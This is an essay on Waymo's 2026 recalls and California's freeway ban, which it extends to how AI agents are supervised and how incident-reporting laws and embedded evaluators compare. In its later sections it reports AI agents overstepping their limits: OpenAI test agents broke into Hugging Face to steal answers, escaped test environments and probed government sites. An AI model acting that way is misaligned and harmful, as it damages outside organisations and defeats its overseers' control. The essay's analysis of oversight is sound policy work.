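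Waymo also seems to have reacted more slowly in the fall. In May, it pulled its cars off the freeways within a day. In October and early November, there were eight entries over five weeks, and its cars were evidently still on Bay Area freeways afterward. Each of the eight should have been more alarming because they came after a fix for the same problem. But they may have looked like isolated mistakes, while the seven in May were impossible to miss because they all happened on one day.

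The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from November 11. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that recurring entries into active construction zones made Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. He also mentioned the traffic break, and said that the earlier restrictions and corrections after May 18 had not prevented new incidents. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. It covers testing as well as paid rides, so Waymo will apparently have to gather much of its evidence in simulation, on closed tracks or in other states. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide.

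The order did not become public for six days, until November 17, whereas the DMV had announced its suspension of Cruise on the day it took effect. The delay is hard to justify for an imminent hazard, although the cars were already off the freeways by then. Road crews in Phoenix or Los Angeles had as much reason as Waymo to want to know about the order.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) gives the same number. The 3,871 figure in one press report is the size of the June recall. The first November recall concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 times this happened in the fall. By the end of November it had no permanent remedy, so it was keeping its cars off freeways.

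The second recall covers manual traffic control, meaning a person directing traffic (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo's cars stopped correctly for police hand signals but then drove on too early, a mistake similar to the one they made with school buses. As in the school bus recall, Waymo had already installed a software update when it filed, and the public again has no figures on whether the updated cars obey.

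### California's new powers

The freeway ban shows why the DMV's new power to restrict part of a service is useful. Before this year, its main formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, and in 2023 it stopped all of Cruise's driverless operations. This time it could remove the dangerous part of Waymo's service without stopping the rest. A regulator with only a drastic penalty will hesitate to use it, particularly when nobody has been hurt. With the new power, the DMV acted within two days of the Burlingame entries.

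The notices of noncompliance that police officers have been able to write since July solve the old problem that a driverless car has no driver to ticket. An officer could have written one for the Waymo that tried to pass the traffic break. The notices carry no fine of their own, so they matter mainly as evidence. That may be no great loss. The Austin district issued tickets of $300, and even one for each of its 19 documented violations would have cost Waymo only:

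19 × $300 = $5,700

A company that expects to run 20,000 cars may change its software to keep its permit, but it will not do so to save $5,700.

California's two emergency rules give a company 30 seconds to answer police and fire crews and two minutes to direct its cars away from an emergency zone. The rules would have helped during San Francisco's power cut, but their time limits are too long for a car about to enter a closed freeway lane. At 60 mph, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds and two miles in two minutes.

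For roadworks, a better approach would be to send companies the closures in advance. The Phoenix zones were planned, so somebody knew when and where each ramp would close. Waymo has since changed its operations to identify planned zones better. A state could require its highway agency to publish every closure in a machine-readable format, and require companies to use it. That wouldn't cover lanes closed at short notice or traffic breaks, which move with the patrol car, so cars would still have to respond correctly to cones and police officers.

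The DMV's regular reports would not have revealed either fault, because when a car speeds through a construction zone without hitting anything, they record only the miles it drove. The DMV had to rely on the Highway Patrol, the company or the public to tell it about such incidents, and it is unclear whether the agency knew of the eight earlier entries before November 9.

### Did the system work?

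Waymo describes the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety, and there is a reasonable case that the system worked. Nobody is known to have been hurt in either the school bus incidents or the fall freeway entries. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school bus fault within weeks and updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, much faster than owners could have taken them to garages. Human drivers pass school buses too, as five did on January 12, and a software update can't correct their behavior. The Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall.

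The argument against this approach is that it made children and road workers part of a test they had not agreed to. The faulty update reached most of the fleet before anyone knew how it affected the cars' behavior near school buses. A television station, bus cameras and a police patrol then supplied much of the evidence. The school district recording the violations asked Waymo for a pause, but Waymo refused.

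Some testing on the public is unavoidable, because these faults are rare. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school bus fault over about 18 million miles, or one for every 1.5 million. Had it tried the update on 100 cars first, each driving 190 miles a day, it would have waited:

1,500,000 ÷ (100 × 190) = 79 days

on average for the first citation. A small trial would therefore probably have missed the fault for weeks. But a stopped school bus is hardly an obscure situation. Waymo could have replayed thousands of recorded encounters with the new software before releasing it, and its later ability to identify the fault suggests that such a test was within reach.

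Waymo's refusal to pause is the hardest decision to defend. The district asked for a pause of a few hours on school days, in one city, when Waymo could not yet know how well its update worked. The company would have lost some fares. If it was right about the update, it could have shown the district its results and resumed after a few weeks.

The cars were repaired quickly, but regulators were slow to check the repairs. NHTSA opened its query 354 days after the school bus update ended, although Austin had recorded a new violation after two weeks. The California DMV accepted a June fix until it had visibly failed.

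Checking whether a recall fix worked need not take a year. If the cars pass no stopped buses illegally in 30,000 encounters, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. A fleet of 3,000 cars would reach 30,000 encounters in four weeks if each car met a stopped bus every other school day. NHTSA already requires quarterly reports on every recall. For driverless fleets, it could replace the count of updated cars in those reports with counts of how often the cars met the same situation again and how often they handled it incorrectly.

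## What the vehicle record implies for other autonomous AI systems

Robotaxis are only a small part of the autonomous AI now in use. *AI agents*, for example, are programs that use an AI model and tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks by themselves. They write software, search databases and send messages, often without anyone watching each step. As with driverless fleets, the companies that build these agents know far more about the agents' mistakes than anyone else.

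Exponent (2026), the engineering firm that reconstructed the Cruise crash, calls road transportation a "useful proving ground or roadmap" for AI in warehouses, hospitals and mines. The comparison is easy to accept for robots, which can hurt people much as cars can, but it is less clear how lessons from a stalled robotaxi apply to a program that edits a company's accounts.

### What Cummings and Koopman conclude

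The engineer Missy Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, draws five lessons from self-driving cars for any kind of algorithmic decision maker:

1. Human errors in coding replace human errors in operation.
2. Failures can take surprising forms.
3. Estimating probabilities is not the same as judgment under uncertainty.
4. Maintaining an AI system is as important as creating it.
5. Companies have to consider the effects on the whole system around it.

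The vehicle record supports most of this list. The Cruise car started moving again with a woman underneath it because a lane was mislabeled on a map. A routine update caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses, and the cars' precautionary requests to confirm decisions contributed to traffic jams in San Francisco during a power cut.

One qualification to the first lesson is that software errors may be much rarer than the human errors they replace. Waymo's cars still fail because of software errors, but the company estimates that they have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The more important difference is that software errors repeat. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post, notes that machines sharing model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) fail "the same way at the same moment". Seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on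 one day in May 2026. The same applies to AI agents, since a company may run thousands of copies of one agent.

Cummings, who has worked at NHTSA, wants stricter rules. Her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, links automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States. That count includes driver assistance, so many of the deaths are probably better evidence about people supervising a nearly reliable system than about cars with no driver. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) asks for clear criteria and certification before companies release such systems to the public. Koopman told a conference in June 2026 that testing alone is not enough (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*).

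Waymo achieved its results without a federal license, but it had to obtain California permits, which let companies remove the safety driver only in stages. Its record therefore doesn't show that certification is unnecessary for AI agents, most of which need no permit.

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks who is responsible when a remote assistant's mistake contributes to an accident. He imagines a shuttle that follows a painted line or a guide wire, so nobody has to steer it. A person who tells this shuttle that the way is clear makes much the same decision as a driver with a foot on the brake, whatever the company calls the job. Koopman expects the same problem with most safety-critical AI that acts in the physical world.

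Having an employee approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day may give the company someone to blame without making anyone safer. If the employee approves a disastrous action without checking it properly, the company can say that a person approved it. Uber similarly had a safety driver in its car in Tempe, and prosecutors charged that driver and not Uber.

There are good reasons to be wary of comparing robotaxis with AI agents. A robotaxi has one task, on mapped streets, and its accidents are usually local. An AI agent may do almost anything a person can do at a computer, and one mistake can affect systems on several continents. On the other hand, *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI in the physical world brings risks of physical harm that purely virtual systems don't. We can therefore learn very little about AI agents from crash rates and staffing ratios.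 The reasons a staffing ratio works for cars are more useful, because we can test whether each one also holds for software.

### Stopping safely

Waymo can manage with one remote agent for every 43 vehicles partly because a car that gets no answer can usually stop and wait. San Francisco's power cut showed that waiting in the wrong place can cause problems, but a stopped car is still much safer than one that keeps driving when the right action is unclear.

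An AI agent is in some ways easier to stop than a driverless vehicle. It has no passengers and no traffic behind it, and a company can leave it paused for a weekend. But stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending emails. If it stops halfway through moving a customer database, some records may be in neither the old system nor the new one. Pausing it also doesn't stop other programs it has started on other machines.

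*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, estimated that only 0.8% of the actions AI agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible. The figure is rough because an AI model classified the actions from limited context, and agents have become more capable since. But it suggests a workable rule of letting an agent work alone until it is about to send, publish or delete something, or make a payment.

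Suppose that an AI agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, that eight of them are irreversible, and that a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. The agent then takes up four minutes of that person's hour:

60 ÷ 4 = 15

One person could serve at most 15 such agents, and fewer if none should have to wait. This ratio is respectable but well below Waymo's.

### Knowing when to ask

Remote assistance works only when the software detects that it needs help. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reports. Days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had given AI agents a cybersecurity test, and they attacked Hugging Face essentially to steal the answers, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents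 found a message board connected with the attack, and 700 joined in.

Better awareness of their own uncertainty would probably not have helped the agents. They had a clear goal and a way to reach it, so they had no reason to ask anyone. Waymo's school bus fault was similar, since the cars drove on without hesitation.

Nor could people have checked every step as it happened. At 30 seconds per action, the work would have taken:

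17,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 142 hours

That would have taken all 70 of Waymo's remote agents two hours, assuming they could judge each step in isolation. The rule about irreversible actions might also have failed, because many steps in a break-in only read or copy data. A better trigger would have been any attempt to reach a system outside the test. Like the proposal to supervise driverless cars at every highway merge, this trigger depends on where the system is, regardless of its confidence.

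People had chances to intervene weeks before the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Uber's managers had likewise recorded their safety drivers but rarely looked at the recordings.

The attack also violated an assumption behind every high staffing ratio, namely that requests for help are mostly independent. If 700 agents had each asked a person for permission at the same moment, the surge would have been far larger than any batch in the queueing models. But one person could have answered them all at once, because the right answer was "no" for every agent. A company that runs many copies of an agent needs a way to stop all of them at once, and someone available at any hour with the authority to use it.

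### Short questions and long ones

A remote agent can often answer a robotaxi in seconds, because the question is about one street and a picture shows most of what matters. An AI agent may present a person with several thousand lines of new code. Suppose an agent works alone for an hour and a person then needs 15 minutes to check the result. The fan-out formula gives:

(60 + 15) ÷ 15 = 5

Now suppose a new version does the same work in six minutes:

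(6 + 15) ÷ 15 = 1.4

The faster agent makes the ratio worse because it finishes sooner, while checking takes as long as before. In both cases the person can check four pieces of work an hour, and adding agents or speeding them up doesn't change that limit.

Many companies will be tempted to check only a sample of the work. If a person checks one piece in ten, the team can produce 40 pieces an hour. But if 1% of them contain a serious error, one of these errors gets through unchecked about every three hours. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether someone can find and undo the error later, which is often possible with code but rarely with a crash.

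### How people supervise AI agents in practice

The February 2026 study also looked at people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These users moved from answering requests toward watching and stepping in. Robotaxi companies made the opposite change when they replaced safety drivers with remote agents. The users' approach can catch errors that the AI agent hasn't noticed, but it depends on people paying attention to something that usually works, which they do badly. The study can't show how many errors the users missed.

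On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is encouraging because it means the software detects some of its own uncertainty, although the comparison doesn't show that it asked about the right things.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. This rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests before approving them, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% if that share of the requests were harmless. As with remote agents, a company could test this by inserting requests that a person ought to refuse and counting how many of them users approve.

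### Six ways to make companies report

When oversight fails, the law decides who hears about it. The designs below differ most in what sets off a report.

| Law or program | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Penalty for false or missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | A crash within 30 seconds of ADS use, with set kinds of harm | Five days, or monthly if minor | NHTSA | Monthly data file, partly redacted | Up to $27,874 per violation per day |
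| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety information that the regulator requires | Set by the regulator | Transport secretary | Not automatic | Fines and up to two years in prison, or 14 if someone dies or is badly hurt |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Any hazard or mistake that someone chooses to report | None, but ten days to gain protection from penalties | NASA | Database without names | None for staying silent |
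| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with a model, a catastrophe, or some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly summary without names, from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
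| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; ten for a death; two for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | None required | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading an authority that asks |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

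The Hugging Face attack was an early test of California's law, which did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. It fell outside the law's main triggers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury. The other main trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's law would probably not have required a report either.

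If NHTSA's order worked this way, a company would not have to report a robotaxi that drove through a closed ramp and into the garage of an unoccupied house. The order does have the same weakness for near misses. But once there is a crash, its triggers are plain facts, such as an opened air bag or a tow truck, so a company can tell that it must report before it knows what went wrong. An equivalent trigger for an AI agent could be entering a system or using a password without authorization from the people responsible for it. That would have covered the Hugging Face incident from the first successful step.

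The starting point of a reporting deadline also matters. NHTSA's deadlines start when a company receives notice of a crash from any source, even an unverified news story. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly has longer to report.

SB 53 goes further than the vehicle rules in one respect. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the bill text published by the law firm Sidley Austin, developers can submit them confidentially, so the state may learn of dangers that the public doesn't.

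### Punishment and protection

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). The law's strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue for a year. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in total fines over its omissions, but its other problems were more serious.

Britain's offences can make managers personally liable when a company gives false safety information or withholds information, with a defense for those who took proper care. American prosecutors had to use a general law on false records against Cruise. A personal duty to disclose would give the lawyer or engineer who reviews a report a strong reason to ask what is missing from it. The British government planned to have the full regime running in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

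Severe penalties can also make people say less. American aviation deals with this by keeping mandatory accident reports separate from confidential reports of lesser events. Airlines must report accidents to the NTSB. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report lesser events to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use these confidential reports to penalize an unintentional violation. These protections make the reports useful for learning about events that mandatory crash reports miss.

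Remote agents have no reporting channel like NASA's program. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which protects passengers but gives the agent a reason to keep quiet about mistakes nobody else noticed. California's SB 53 gives staff at AI companies a little more protection. CalMatters reports that the law bars retaliation against employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents and raise the alarm. Members of the public can report incidents too. But an engineer who regrets ignoring a warning sign needs something closer to NASA's program.

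### Witnesses

Companies were seldom the only source of facts about driverless vehicles. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded illegal passes, passengers filmed the cars they were riding in as they went through construction zones, and a school camera in Santa Monica helped correct NHTSA's first account of a crash. Insurers and police departments keep their own records. A robotaxi also carries a license plate and usually a company's name, so a witness can identify it in a complaint.

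An AI agent that attacks another organization can leave evidence there. Hugging Face detected a break-in and disclosed it before OpenAI said anything. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) says that in September 2026 the research lab Transluce reported a failed attempt by AI agents to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce could say only that the agents appeared to come from OpenAI. The same month, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health statistics portal 98 days earlier, on June 18.

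If an AI agent deceives its developer inside the developer's own network, there may be no outside witness. The company owns the logs and decides who reads them. The vehicle record gives little reason to trust that arrangement. Tesla withheld its crash narratives for almost a year, and Cruise's report omitted the most serious part of its crash even though a hospital, the fire department and a city official knew something about it.

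### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced programs in which outside researchers work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as the reason that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

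Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Their terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Main limit on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
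| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can redact set categories of information, and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Nothing from conversations with staff, unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

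A company can remove much of the evidence from an outside review even if it can't veto the findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. But METR's first major report since the access was announced, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take on trust much of METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

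Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had not yet reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

Still, the access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. The difference is small, and the public sentence may have been a fair summary.

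OpenAI's program gives assessors less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable to that. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with any employee who isn't on an approved list, and assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Cruise's employees discussed the dragging on Slack while their company was telling reporters that the car had stopped. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

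Some terms of OpenAI's embedded evaluator program are better than they first appear. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but doubts that Goodfire's part differs much from contract work.

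The most troubling restriction is that Transluce can't publish findings about models OpenAI uses only internally. Those models most need an outside evaluator because they have no customers who might notice their mistakes. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management, but it isn't a regulator.

Regulators see what driverless car companies keep from the public. NHTSA received Tesla's blacked-out narratives in full, and it knows how many school bus incidents it attributes to Waymo, although it can't publish the total. No such arrangement covers METR's report. When a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted version, the company's head for the UK and Ireland refused on December 4 (White, 2026). White accepted in the letter that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify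 METR's work".

Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit. Details of how to speed up AI research might help a reckless developer build something dangerous, whereas a robotaxi's request rate might help a competitor schedule its staff. A parliamentary committee may also be a poor place to keep secrets. These risks are a reason to give the evidence to an agency that can protect it, but they don't justify leaving every government unable to check it.

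Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't cancel an inspection halfway through or decide what the government may read. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. For the comparison to hold, the proposal would have to let evaluators finish a check that the company wants to drop and send their full report to a public authority.
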